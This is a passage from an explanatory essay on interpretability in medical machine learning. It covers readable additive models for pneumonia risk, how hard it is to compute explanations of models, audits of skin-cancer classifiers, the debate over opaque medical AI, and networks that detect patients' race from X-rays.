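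A model of this kind also becomes harder to read as it grows. Caruana and colleagues trained another on 195,901 hospital patients, with 3,956 features each, to predict who would be back in hospital within 30 days. It had more than 4,000 terms. They showed the six terms that raised the predicted risk most for each of three patients, rather than the whole model. One of these patients had a 93% predicted chance of returning, and the largest contributions came from 40 earlier inpatient visits, 19 of them in the past year. This explains one prediction well, but someone looking for another rule like the asthma one would still have thousands of graphs to go through.

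### Do readable models cost accuracy?

Caruana and colleagues measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model predicts a higher risk for a randomly chosen patient who died than for a randomly chosen survivor. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. For readmission, AUC compares patients who returned within 30 days with those who did not.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | 30-day readmission |
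|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Random forest (many decision trees, averaged) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small models, added in sequence) | 0.849 | 0.784 |
| Additive model, curves only | 0.854 | 0.780 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 | 0.783 |

The additive model with pairs scored highest on pneumonia and was level with the best opaque model on readmission. The comparison doesn't include a new neural network. Caruana and colleagues say only that the old network beat logistic regression by about 0.02 on these patients, which would put it at roughly 0.86, about the same as the additive model.

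They also mention a second pneumonia data set, where the network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77. The original study doesn't really support the conclusion that the team gave up much accuracy by choosing a readable model. Cooper, Abraham and colleagues (2005), in *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia*, trained 11 models on 1,601 patients to predict death, severe complications or certain admissions to intensive care. The best was an average of ten networks with 15,104 weights each, which scored 0.863. A set of 35 learned rules scored 0.851, and the difference was not statistically significant. Logistic regression scored 0.774, but it had scored 0.828 when trained on only 1,200 of the same patients. Such a large drop with more data probably means that something went wrong, and the researchers suspected the way the method selected its variables.

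Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, made the best-known case against the trade-off in her 2019 article *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. She argues that when the variables are meaningful and researchers prepare the data properly, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones. A readable model can even be more accurate, because people can find and correct its mistakes. In one of her examples, a short rule list using only age, sex and prior offences predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary program used in US courts.

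Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results. If a data set allows many different models with nearly the same accuracy, at least one of them is likely to be simple. The models in the 1990s pneumonia study were about equally accurate but made different mistakes. Cooper and colleagues used five of them to select the 40% of patients with the lowest predicted risk. Of the patients who died, 53 were selected by at least one model, but only 7 by all five.

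But a simple, accurate model may exist without anyone knowing how to find it. Medical experts had to divide each measurement into ranges by hand for logistic regression to work properly. When Caruana and colleagues gave their additive model the same ranges, it lost about 0.01 of AUC, so most of its lead had come from fitting detailed curves to the measurements. Statisticians invented additive models in the 1980s, but when Caruana and colleagues fitted the curves with splines, an older and smoother method, accuracy fell closer to that of logistic regression. The more accurate method, which builds the curves from small trees, dates from 2012 and 2013, long after the project had chosen a model for its patients.

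The main reply to Rudin is that the pneumonia data were unusually convenient. Doctors had already summarised each patient as 46 named findings. An image has only pixels, and a curve for one pixel's brightness would mean nothing to a reader, because the same pixel may show skin in one photograph and background in the next. Tables for pairs of pixels don't help much, since a million-pixel image has about 500 billion pairs, and recognising a mole takes many pixels at once, which could be anywhere in the picture. Language poses a similar problem because a word's contribution depends on the words around it, and sometimes on words several pages back.

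Rudin accepts that deep networks outperform other models on images but thinks they can be made more readable. She and her colleagues built networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the photograph with parts of training photographs, with accuracy close to that of ordinary networks. A reader can see which parts were matched, but not why they were rated as similar, because an ordinary deep network still computes the similarity.

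Evidence from 2025 is mixed, even for tables of data. Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common alternatives on twenty data sets, and concluded that there was no strict trade-off between accuracy and readability. But Hollmann and colleagues published TabPFN, a large network trained beforehand on millions of artificial tables, and reported that it clearly outperformed earlier methods, including carefully tuned collections of decision trees, on data sets of up to 10,000 examples. The 9,847 pneumonia patients would fit within that limit. So Rudin's claim holds up well against the opaque models that most people were using when she made it, but newer ones may be more accurate than readable models. Even then, a small gain in AUC would not have helped the Pittsburgh team, because their test patients had all been in hospital too, and a model that learned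 the asthma pattern would have scored better on them.

### How hard explanations are to compute

People usually say that linear models and decision trees are easier to understand than networks without saying how they would measure this. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) propose measuring it by how much computation it takes to answer certain questions about a model's decisions. They consider models with yes-or-no inputs and a yes-or-no output.

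Suppose a model admits a patient to hospital if the following total is at least 4, where each finding counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent (the numbers are invented):

3 × fever + 2 × low blood pressure + 2 × confusion + 1 × cough

A patient with fever and low blood pressure scores 5, so the model admits them. The smallest change that would reverse this decision is changing one input, since without the fever the score would be 2. The smallest set of inputs sufficient to settle the decision is fever and low blood pressure together, which guarantee 5 points whether or not the patient has confusion or a cough. Fever alone is not enough, since it guarantees only 3.

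Questions like these could have exposed the asthma problem if someone had asked about a patient with asthma whom the model recommended sending home. If the smallest change that would have led it to recommend admission was removing the asthma, any doctor would have noticed the mistake.

For a linear model like this one, a computer can answer both questions by sorting the inputs by how much they support the decision and taking the strongest first. A decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin. Barceló and colleagues consider diagrams that never test the same input twice on one path. Their networks use the same kind of unit as the toy network described earlier. The worst-case computing times are as follows, where "fast" means the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

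| Question | Decision diagram | Linear model | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes reverse the decision? | fast | fast | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient set of at most k inputs? | NP-complete | fast | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this particular set sufficient? | fast | fast | coNP-complete |
| With some inputs fixed, how many of the possible cases get a yes? | fast | #P-complete | #P-complete |

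For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but no one knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe there is none. A coNP-complete problem is similar, except that a computer can quickly check a counterexample instead of a solution. To prove that a set of a network's inputs is sufficient, someone has to show that no combination of the remaining inputs can change the output, and 46 yes-or-no findings have about 70 trillion combinations. Finding the smallest sufficient set for a network is harder still because even checking a candidate is hard, which is roughly what Σ₂ᵖ-complete means. #P-complete problems involve counting solutions, which can be hard even when finding one is easy.

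Networks are worst or joint worst in every row, which agrees with the common opinion. But some questions about the readable models are also hard to answer. In a decision diagram, the inputs on a patient's path are always a sufficient set, and a computer can quickly check whether any given smaller set is also sufficient. However, there may be a great many smaller sets to check, and no known method reliably avoids the search. To calculate what share of patients with asthma a linear model would admit, treating all combinations of the other findings as equally likely, a computer has to count the combinations of weights that reach the threshold, which is intractable in the worst case.

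Barceló and colleagues do not claim that this is the right definition of interpretability. Their results concern the hardest models of each type, so a particular network may be much easier to deal with. A fast method can also be useless to a person if the decision diagram has a billion branches. The answer to one of these questions concerns only a single decision and may leave the rest of the model as obscure as before.

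The additive model falls between these types. If all its inputs are yes-or-no and it has no pair tables, each curve reduces to a single weight, and the results for linear models apply. Pair tables can make it much harder to check whether a set of findings is sufficient. A computer has to find the least favourable values for all the other findings, and the least favourable value for one can depend on the value chosen for another. In the worst case, this is as hard as the same check on a network. But the pneumonia model has only ten pairs. If its inputs were all yes-or-no, fixing one finding from each pair would leave only separate curves, so a computer would have to try at most 1,024 combinations of values for the fixed findings.

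*Additive Models Explained* (2025) finds that the computation needed to explain such models depends heavily on what kinds of input they accept and whether they predict a number or a category. Combining readable models can also make explanations harder to compute. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) finds that a small group of decision trees can still be explained quickly, but explaining even a small fixed number of linear models that vote together can be intractable.

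Other researchers have changed what an explanation must guarantee. *Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) looks for sets of inputs that settle the decision with high probability instead of certainty, which allows shorter explanations. *Hard to Explain* (2024) considers explanations that only have to hold for realistic inputs. A strictly sufficient set for a pneumonia patient has to hold even for impossible patients, such as someone who has cancer but whose number of diseases is zero. Leaving out such patients would give doctors more relevant explanations, but a computer would then have to determine which patients are possible, and that can require more computation.

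## The skin-cancer network and Mukherjee's essay of 2017

The pneumonia models used findings that doctors had already named, whereas the skin-cancer network used photographs. In January 2017, Esteva, Kuprel and colleagues at Stanford reported in *Dermatologist–level classification of skin cancer with deep neural networks* that their network could tell skin cancers from harmless lesions about as well as dermatologists could. That April, the cancer physician and writer Siddhartha Mukherjee discussed the work in "A.I. Versus M.D.", an essay in *The New Yorker* about how automated diagnosis might affect medicine. He likened a network that cannot explain its answers to an experienced doctor who cannot explain a hunch.

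### Training on photographs

Esteva and colleagues started with Inception v3, a Google network already trained to sort about 1.28 million everyday photographs into 1,000 categories of object. They replaced the last layer, which assigned those categories, with a new one for skin diseases, then trained all the layers further on pictures of skin. This method, called transfer learning, works because edges, colours and textures matter in both kinds of picture. It suited the team because they had only about a tenth as many skin images as the everyday photographs used in the original training.

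The 129,450 skin images came from 18 online collections and Stanford's medical centre, and they covered 2,032 diseases. Dermatologists arranged the diseases in a tree with three main branches: benign growths, malignant growths, and conditions that are not growths, such as inflammation. Many diseases had too few images to learn from, so an algorithm went down the tree and grouped similar ones into 757 training classes with fewer than 1,000 images each. Training on these finer classes improved accuracy at sorting images into nine broad groups, from 48.9% for a network trained directly on the nine groups to 55.4% for the one trained on 757 classes.

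For each image, the finished network gives 757 probabilities, one for each disease class. To get the probability of melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, the team added up the probabilities of all the melanoma classes. The network learned only from pixels and disease names, and nobody told it what a border or a colour pattern was.

### The tests against dermatologists

In a preliminary test, the network sorted images into the three main branches of the tree and got 72.1% right. Two dermatologists who sorted 180 of the images scored 65.6% and 66.0%. With nine groups, the dermatologists nearly matched the network, scoring 53.3% and 55.0%. Esteva and colleagues call these results inconclusive because many of the "correct" answers were other dermatologists' opinions, unconfirmed by biopsy. With only 180 images, chance could also shift a dermatologist's score by three or four points.

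The main tests used only lesions with a biopsy result. For each image, the dermatologists said whether they would biopsy or treat the lesion, or reassure the patient. Some images came from a dermoscope, a magnifying instrument that shows structures beneath the surface of the skin.

| Test | Malignant | Benign | Dermatologists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carcinoma or harmless keratosis, photographs | 65 | 70 | 25 |
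| Melanoma or mole, photographs | 33 | 97 | 22 |
| Melanoma or mole, dermoscope images | 71 | 40 | 21 |

The network gives a probability, so someone has to choose the threshold above which a lesion counts as cancer. A low threshold catches more cancers (higher sensitivity) but also flags more harmless lesions (lower specificity). Esteva and colleagues plotted the network's results at every threshold as a curve and each dermatologist's results as a point. Most of the points fell below the curve, so for each of those dermatologists there was a threshold at which the network would have caught as many cancers with fewer false alarms. The area under the curve (AUC) ranged from 0.91 to 0.96, according to *Artificial intelligence powers digital medicine* (Fogel and Kvedar, 2018).

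The Stanford paper's main claim is that the network performed "on par with all tested experts", and it adds that the network beat the average dermatologist. Both claims are about judging images. Esteva and colleagues acknowledge that dermatologists normally use more than the look of a single lesion, and that the network still needed testing in a clinic. The team also made the task easier by counting only the relevant classes. In the melanoma tests, for example, the network only had to tell melanomas from moles.

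The photograph test was also small. It had 33 melanomas, so catching one more or one fewer changes the sensitivity by three percentage points. A quarter of the lesions were melanomas, a far higher share than a family doctor would see. If a network catches 90% of melanomas and clears 75% of moles, and a clinic photographs 1,000 lesions, ten of them melanomas and the rest moles, the network would flag nine melanomas and about 250 moles.

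Some accounts of Mukherjee's essay made the result sound stronger. Harriet Hall, a retired family physician, wrote in Science-Based Medicine that researchers had trained a computer to recognise melanomas and that it outperformed expert dermatologists by 72% to 66%. Those figures come from the preliminary three-way sort, which had no melanoma category. MIT Sloan Management Review's *But Will the Algorithms Have Empathy?* gives the same percentages for 14,000 images and says that 21 dermatologists then reviewed about 2,000 more, but the main tests contained 376 images in total. The 14,000 images are probably the ninth of the data that the team held back in each round of preliminary testing, and the 2,000 are probably the full set of 1,942 biopsied lesions. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, from 2024, classes the network's performance as "comparable"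 to the dermatologists', which is closer to the original claim.

Other groups soon reported similar results with their own networks, but the Stanford result itself was harder to check. *Enhanced classifier training to improve precision of a convolutional neural network* says that nobody could reproduce or validate it, because the team had not released the training or test data or used a public benchmark. This is a little unfair, since Esteva and colleagues say the test images are available from two archives, though they did restrict access to the training data.

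### Looking for a rule about borders

Dermatologists have written rules for telling a melanoma from a mole. Under the ABCD rule, as *Melanoma and Nevus Skin Lesion Classification* describes it, a doctor gives a lesion up to two points for asymmetry, a point for each of eight segments where the border ends abruptly, a point for each colour from a list of six, and a point for each of several structures, such as dots. In the standard version, the doctor then weights the points:

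score = 1.3 × asymmetry + 0.1 × border + 0.5 × colours + 0.5 × structures

A score above 5.45 suggests melanoma. A lesion that is asymmetrical along both axes, with an abrupt border in four segments, four colours and three structures, scores 2.6 + 0.4 + 2 + 1.5 = 6.5. Anyone can see that the border added only 0.4, and that the lesion would still score above 5.45 without it. The rule is less exact than the formula looks, because the doctor still has to judge by eye what counts as abrupt, and *A Comparison of Skin Lesions' Diagnoses Between AI-Based Image Classification* describes a version that divides the border into four segments instead of eight.

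Older melanoma programs worked in a similar way. In Fogel and Kvedar's example, a designer enters rules for detecting asymmetry and irregular borders. The Stanford network has no such rules to look up.

The network's early layers apply small grids of weights to every patch of the image. For example, a unit that subtracts each pixel from its left-hand neighbour would turn a row of four pixels with brightnesses 9, 9, 2 and 2 into 0, 7 and 0. It would respond where light skin meets a dark lesion, and in the same way to the edge of a hair or a shadow. Later layers combine such responses over increasingly large areas. The last layer before the output has 2,048 activations, and each has a separate weight for each of the 757 classes, so the final step alone uses about 1.55 million weights.

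An irregular border would change many of the 2,048 activations, but so would a different colour or camera angle. Training adjusted the weights only to get the disease names right and did nothing to give border irregularity its own unit. A researcher could measure border irregularity in a thousand photographs and check whether some combination of activations tracks it. If one did, the network would contain that information, but the diagnosis might not depend on it.

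Esteva and colleagues tried two ways of examining how the network worked. First, they compressed the 2,048 activations into two dimensions and plotted 932 images. Lesions with the same disease formed clusters, which is good evidence that the network separates the diseases but doesn't show which features it uses. They also made saliency maps, a kind of post hoc explanation that shades each pixel by how strongly it affects the network's error. In nine example images, the shading lay mostly over the lesions, and the team concluded that the network ignored the background and healthy skin.

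Even if a saliency map were dark all along a lesion's border, a reader couldn't tell from it whether the border's shape, colour or sharpness mattered. The team's method also discards plus and minus signs, so the maps can't show whether darkening a pixel would make a melanoma diagnosis more or less likely.

### Mukherjee's argument

According to Hall's summary, Mukherjee opens with trainee doctors learning to spot early strokes on brain scans. One notices an area that just "looks funny". Later scans show a stroke developing there, and the trainee admits that no rule book would have led to that spot. Medical schools teach diagnosis as a series of steps: collect the facts, list possible causes, weigh them up and test the most likely one. But Mukherjee argues that experienced doctors often recognise a disease as people recognise a rhinoceros, without first considering other animals. The NESS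 (2019), a website run by sceptics, calls this the gestalt approach and says it is the one at which human doctors excel.

If experts rely on patterns they can't put into words, a program made of stated rules will lack part of their skill. Mukherjee's example is software meant to help radiologists read mammograms. Hall reports that doctors using it did more biopsies but found fewer small invasive breast cancers, the ones they most wanted to catch. MIT Sloan Management Review gives a milder account, in which detections did not rise but false positives jumped.

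A neural network avoids this difficulty by learning from examples, much as the trainee did. It can therefore learn patterns that no one has stated, but its makers can't state them afterwards either.

Mukherjee did not conclude that machines should replace doctors. He watched a dermatologist at work and noticed that, besides naming a rash, she asked why the patient had it, for instance whether it had appeared after a change of shampoo. He also pointed out that medical discoveries often begin with a chance observation in the clinic, and he worried that doctors who rely on machines will lose their skills. Pearson, in *AI think piece*, quotes his comparison with a parent who fears that a child with a spell-checker will never learn to spell.

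The point about asking why is good but has little to do with opacity. The dermatologist wanted to know what had caused the rash. A network whose only input is a photograph would have no information about the shampoo, even if people understood every weight in it. MYCIN could ask questions and show its reasons, but it couldn't have found a cause outside its rules either. Both limits come from how narrowly people defined the task.

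Opacity matters more for discovery. If the network detects a sign of melanoma that dermatologists don't know about, patients may benefit, but nobody learns what the sign is. The mathematicians who used a network to study knots got around this problem by measuring which inputs mattered to its predictions. This was easier for them because each input was a known property of a knot, whereas the skin-cancer network's inputs are individual pixels.

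### Is a doctor's intuition opaque in the same way?

The trainee and the network both have inference opacity, since neither can give the steps that led to the answer. Hall compares the trainee's hunch to recognising an aunt, which everyone can do but cannot teach. Asking doctors to explain a snap judgement afterwards may not help much, because people can usually find a reason, whether or not it produced the judgement.

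In some ways the doctor is harder to study than the network. Researchers can print out the strengths of a network's connections, compare how copies of it answer when one spot on a scan is altered, and retrain it with some of the examples left out. They can't print out the strengths of the connections in a trainee's brain, and a trainee shown the altered scan would remember the original. Nor can anyone repeat a medical education without one of the patients.

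But unlike the skin network, the trainee could point to the suspicious area, so that colleagues could look at it and follow it up, and could take into account which side of the patient's body was weak. Because doctors have similar eyes and training, they also have a fair idea of what might mislead a colleague, such as tiredness, a blurred image or a memorable recent case, but not of what might mislead a network. This seems the most important difference in practice, since people can guard against errors they can imagine.

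None of this makes intuition reliable. According to Bedside Rounds, a podcast on the history of medicine, forward-thinking physicians had realised by the 1960s that all diagnoses are subject to variation and disagreement. The specialists who judged MYCIN's prescriptions often disagreed, and the two dermatologists in the Stanford team's preliminary test were wrong about a third of the time. There is reason to trust a doctor's hunches when later scans or biopsies keep confirming them. Hospitals could check a network's diagnoses the same way, perhaps faster, because the network can classify thousands of old cases in an afternoon.

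### Treatments that worked before anyone knew why

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that a record of this kind is the evidence doctors should ask for. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* (Chan, 2023) describes London's main examples. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for decades, and researchers still can't fully explain its effect. Structural engineers can explain why a bridge will hold because they know most of the relevant causes, but doctors often have to act knowing much less.

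London adds that doctors have harmed patients by trusting plausible explanations. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed that removing as much tissue as possible would stop breast cancer from returning, and trials eventually proved them wrong. London proposes that regulators treat a network rather like a drug, approving it for a particular task after trials against the best alternative and checking it again as conditions change. He thinks choosing a less accurate model merely because people can understand it would lead to more deaths. He thinks even the asthma rule supports him, because the mistake there was trying to answer a question with records that were unsuitable for it.

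Berman Chan, also a philosopher, objects that good care includes explanation. A patient who hears an upsetting diagnosis may refuse to believe it unless the doctor can say how it came about. Patients also need reasons in order to choose between treatments and put up with the side effects. A doctor who merely passes on a network's answer can't give them those reasons.

Chan also thinks that the comparison with lithium fails. A doctor who prescribes lithium doesn't know how it works, but does know which facts about the patient led to the decision, and can look up who took part in the trials and how many improved. A doctor who uses an opaque network may know which facts it was given, but not which of them affected its output.

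This objection is stronger against some networks than others. If a trial had tested a melanoma classifier on several thousand patients, a doctor could look up how often it was right for people of a given age and skin colour, much as with lithium. Chan's objection is stronger against a program that combines scattered data to recommend a drug for a condition nobody has tested it on, because the doctor then has neither a reason for the recommendation nor a relevant trial.

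Chan would allow opaque programs when a patient is so badly off that there is little to lose, or when the program acts as a "co-pilot", making a suggestion that the doctor can confirm independently. Chan's example of a co-pilot is a spell-checker, which Mukherjee used as a warning. Both have a point, because writers can check a suggested spelling, but only if they can still spell. Chan accepts that inexperienced doctors might defer to the program, and suggests that they could wait to use it until they have more experience.

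For skin cancer, the co-pilot condition covers only one of the two kinds of decision. If the network flags a lesion, a biopsy can show whether it was right, and a false alarm leaves the patient with a small scar and some worry. But if the network gives a low probability and the doctor sends the patient home without a biopsy, nobody checks the result, and a missed melanoma looks the same as a harmless lesion until it grows.

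Other critics reply to London that the aim is healthier patients, which a more accurate model does not guarantee. Doctors may ignore a correct warning because they can't see the reason for it, or follow a mistaken one they would have rejected had they seen the reason. A slightly less accurate model that doctors can understand might do more good. A trial could test this by comparing the outcomes of patients whose doctors used each kind of model.

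Another difference between a network and lithium seems more serious. Lithium is the same substance in every hospital, and human bodies vary less in how they handle it than photographs vary from one another. A trial of a network supports using it on pictures like those in the trial, but it is hard to tell which pictures are alike without knowing what the network responds to.

### The forecast about radiologists

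Mukherjee interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who helped develop deep learning. Pearson quotes Hinton talking about his wife's pancreatic cancer and his son's skin cancer, which doctors at first mistook for a melanoma. "Why not let machines help us?" Hinton asked. He also forecast in the essay that networks would outdo radiologists in five years, or perhaps ten. MIT Sloan Management Review reports that 69% of attendees at an MIT conference on AI expected machines to be the main interpreters of most medical images by 2020.

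Five years from the essay ended in 2022, and ten will end in 2027. Radiologists are still in demand. Deena Mousa reported in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that American diagnostic radiology training programmes had offered a record 1,208 places that year, and that vacancy rates were at an all-time high. Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that he had been speaking only about image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

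Employment is a poor measure of how well networks read images, since radiologists also do other work and hospitals order more scans every year. Breast-cancer screening gives better evidence. In the Swedish MASAI trial, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women either to the usual reading by two radiologists or to reading with a network's help. The network scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. Only the riskiest mammograms went to two radiologists, and the rest went to one. In results from 2025, screening with the network detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it. Radiologists did 44% less reading, and there was no clear rise in false alarms.

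Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so finding more is not always a benefit. The researchers therefore also counted the cancers diagnosed between screenings, which are often dangerous ones that screening missed. In 2026 they reported 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with the network and 1.76 without it. The difference could have been due to chance, but the result showed that the lighter workload had not led to more missed cancers.

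The old rule-based mammogram software had failed by this standard, and London's approach would favour the network. But a radiologist looked at every mammogram in the trial, so the trial did not show that a network alone does better than radiologists. The trial also tested one system in one country's screening programme, where technicians take the pictures in a standard way, whereas people photograph moles with whatever phone they have.

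### What skin classifiers respond to

In a widely repeated story, retold on the blog drkmchow (2024), researchers found that their skin-cancer network had learned to detect rulers instead of cancer. Doctors often put a ruler beside a lesion that worries them, so rulers were more common in the pictures of cancers. A ruler would then be a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but has nothing to do with the disease. The story is plausible, but people usually tell it without figures for how much a ruler changed the predictions. Someone could measure that by adding a ruler to pictures of harmless moles.

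In *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues looked for influences that nobody had thought of, unlike the ruler, which is easy to test for once somebody has thought of it. They examined five skin classifiers, including two phone apps and DeepDerm, a reconstruction of the Stanford network which other researchers had trained on the original data. They published the finished study in December 2023 as *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI*.

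For each classifier, the researchers trained a second network to alter photographs of lesions. It produced two realistic variants of each photograph, one that the classifier would classify as benign and one that it would classify as malignant, changing only what affected the classifier's answer. Two dermatologists then looked at thousands of these pairs without knowing which variant was which. They said which looked more like a melanoma and described in their own words how the pictures differed. If the malignant variants usually had darker lesions, for instance, then darker lesions made that classifier more likely to diagnose cancer.

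Much of what they found was reassuring. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and it nearly always pointed towards melanoma, as it does for dermatologists. More colours in a lesion usually did the same. DeepDerm and the two phone apps also responded to irregular networks of pigment, a recognised warning sign. Uneven borders were a distinctive influence on one classifier, ModelDerm, but not on DeepDerm. So people can partly work out a rule about borders, even though they can't find it by inspecting the weights.

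The classifiers also responded to things outside the lesion. In dermoscope images, hair on the surrounding skin often made a benign answer more likely, and two of the classifiers leaned towards benign when the skin had pronounced grooves. Hair and grooves may be indirect clues to the patient's age or the part of the body shown. Responding to a pink tint over the whole image is harder to justify, since the tint probably comes from the lighting or the camera. DeGrave and colleagues tested the effect of tint by shifting the colours of 20,260 images. When the images were pinker, DeepDerm gave more benign answers and Scanoma, one of the phone apps, gave more malignant ones. DeepDerm's output changed most, falling by 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1.

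Esteva and colleagues had concluded from their saliency maps that their network ignored the background. DeepDerm is a reconstruction of that network, so the original may have behaved differently, but a saliency map would probably not have revealed the effect of a tint in either. Su-In Lee, who co-led the audit, explains in the Allen School's *More than skin deep* (2024) that such maps are good at showing which regions matter, but dermatologists care about textures and tones that occur in the same place.

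The audit could find only differences that a dermatologist can see and describe, so it would have missed any pattern that means nothing to people. The number of pairs in which a difference appeared is only a rough guide to how much that difference affects the classifier. The audit produced a list of influences and their usual directions, but nobody could use that list to calculate a classifier's answer for a new photograph. Producing it took ten picture-altering networks, one for each classifier on each of two image collections, as well as the dermatologists' work. The team couldn't examine some other well-known classifiers because their makers refused to share them.

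In ordinary photographs, darker skin around a lesion made all five classifiers more likely to classify it as malignant. The effect was strongest in the one trained only on pictures of light skin. DeGrave and colleagues could not tell whether the cause was skin colour itself or dim lighting, because their altered pictures did not separate the two. Either would be a problem for people with dark skin, because cameras often reproduce their skin poorly.

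*Disparities in dermatology AI performance on a diverse, curated clinical image set* (Daneshjou, Vodrahalli and colleagues, 2022) had already introduced a test set with varied skin tones and uncommon diseases, because developers had not tested most models on either. In DeGrave's audit, none of the five classifiers did well on it. Health services have nevertheless begun to adopt such programs. In 2025 the Basque health service was preparing to introduce Quantus Skin, so that family doctors could send its risk estimate to a hospital dermatologist with the photograph. *Mole or cancer?* (2025), an investigation by the Spanish news organisation Civio, reported that the program got one in three melanomas wrong and left out patients with dark skin.

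## X-ray networks that recognise a patient's race

The audit of skin classifiers worked because dermatologists could see and describe how two pictures differed. With X-rays, researchers have found networks responding to something no radiologist has been able to point out. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained networks to predict patients' self-reported race from a scan alone. The networks were very good at it, although radiologists widely believe the task is almost impossible.

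The team wanted to explain an earlier finding that networks diagnosing disease from chest X-rays made different errors for different racial groups, even when given only the image. *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs* is about the error of calling a sick patient healthy, which can leave the patient untreated. According to Gichoya and colleagues, such networks would make this mistake more often with Black patients and women. One possible reason was that the networks could detect race.

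Gichoya and colleagues treat race as a social category, and note that people differ more genetically within races than between them. This makes it harder to guess what in an X-ray could reveal a patient's race. The table gives the AUC for identifying Black patients, first on new patients from the same source and then on scans from other sources.

| Scans | Patients | AUC, same source | AUC, other sources |
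|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, Boston (MIMIC-CXR) | 53,073 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.98 |
| Chest X-rays, Stanford (CheXpert) | 65,400 | 0.98 | 0.96–0.97 |
| Chest X-rays, Emory University | 90,518 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Chest CT scans | 512 | 0.96 | 0.87–0.90 |
| Mammograms | 27,160 | 0.81 | not tested |
| Neck X-rays | 997 | 0.91 | not tested |
| Hand X-rays | 691 | 0.87 | not tested |

The chest X-ray networks did hardly any worse on scans from another hospital. They should have done much worse if they had learned only one hospital's practices.

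### The search for the cue

Gichoya and colleagues tested the possible cues one at a time. For facts about the patient, they checked whether the fact alone could predict race, and often whether the network could still recognise race among patients who were similar in that respect.

Body-mass index was not the main cue. Alone, it predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, barely better than guessing, and the network trained on Emory's X-rays still scored between 0.92 and 0.99 within each of four weight groups. However, an X-ray also shows how fat and muscle are distributed, which the index doesn't measure. For mammograms, breast density alone gave an AUC of 0.54, and density and age together gave 0.61, compared with 0.81 for the network.

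Two tests suggest that the networks were not simply detecting diseases that are more common among Black Americans. The recorded diagnoses predicted race with an AUC of at most 0.61, and among patients whose X-rays showed nothing wrong, the network still scored between 0.91 and 0.95. However, a network trained on data with an equal distribution of disease had an AUC of only 0.75, which the paper lists in a table without discussing. Balancing the data may have left too few images for good training, or disease may matter more than the other tests suggest.

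A model that combined age, sex, disease and body size reached only 0.65, far below what the network achieved with the image.

Bone density was another possible explanation, because studies have found that it is higher on average in Black patients. Bone looks bright on an X-ray, so the team capped every pixel at 60% of full brightness and trained new networks on the altered images. These networks scored 0.96 on the Boston X-rays and 0.94 on Stanford's, so they could recognise race without the brightest pixels. However, the researchers had no way to check whether some bone remained visible, and a cap on brightness would leave the outline of a rib against the darker lung.

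The researchers also considered whether years of social disadvantage might change the body in ways the networks could detect. If so, the networks should identify race more accurately in older patients, but their accuracy was about the same at every age.

The team next altered the images. *Reading Race* (Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the same study, describes these tests in more detail. The team divided each chest X-ray into nine equal patches. Networks trained with any one patch blacked out scored 0.90 or 0.91 at telling white patients from others, so the cue could not be, for example, a marker that technicians place in one corner. Networks trained on only one patch scored 0.87 or 0.88 with those in the top row, 0.81 or 0.82 with those in the middle, and 0.75, 0.60 and 0.75 with those at the bottom. Gichoya and colleagues write that one ninth of the image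 was usually almost as good as the whole, which is fair for the top row but not for the bottom one.

In another test, the team took a network trained on whole X-rays and showed it either the lungs alone or everything except the lungs. The AUC was between 0.68 and 0.74 for the lungs and between 0.85 and 0.87 for the rest, compared with 0.93 or 0.94 for the whole image. Much of whatever the network was using lay outside the lungs, which are what doctors usually order a chest X-ray to examine.

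The researchers also separated coarse structure from fine texture. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, which can be arranged in a diagram with the broadest gradations of light and dark at the centre and the finest detail at the edge. A low-pass filter keeps only the patterns inside a circle of a chosen diameter, which blurs the image. A high-pass filter removes the patterns inside the circle. The team trained new networks on the filtered images. With low-pass filtering, accuracy stayed high until the diameter was down to about 10 and the images were badly blurred. With high-pass filtering, accuracy remained high until the diameter reached about 100, by which point the radiologists on the team could no longer tell that the images were X-rays.

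Neither coarse structure nor fine texture was necessary for recognising a patient's race. Even a narrow band of patterns, between diameters 10 and 25, gave an AUC of 0.86 for white patients.

Shrinking the images made more difference. Accuracy stayed above 0.95 down to 160 × 160 pixels and then fell, but it was still between 0.63 and 0.66 at 4 × 4 pixels. Adding noise to the test images reduced the AUC to between 0.74 and 0.80, and blurring them reduced it to between 0.64 and 0.72. (A table in the 2021 version gives lower figures for both.) These are large drops, although the networks could still detect race in noisy images, as Gichoya and colleagues conclude. The networks may have done worse partly because they had trained only on clean images, unlike the networks in the filter tests.

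Finally, the team checked whether differences in equipment could explain the result. Networks trained on scans from a single machine model or a single hospital still predicted race well, so differences between machines or hospitals can't be the whole explanation.

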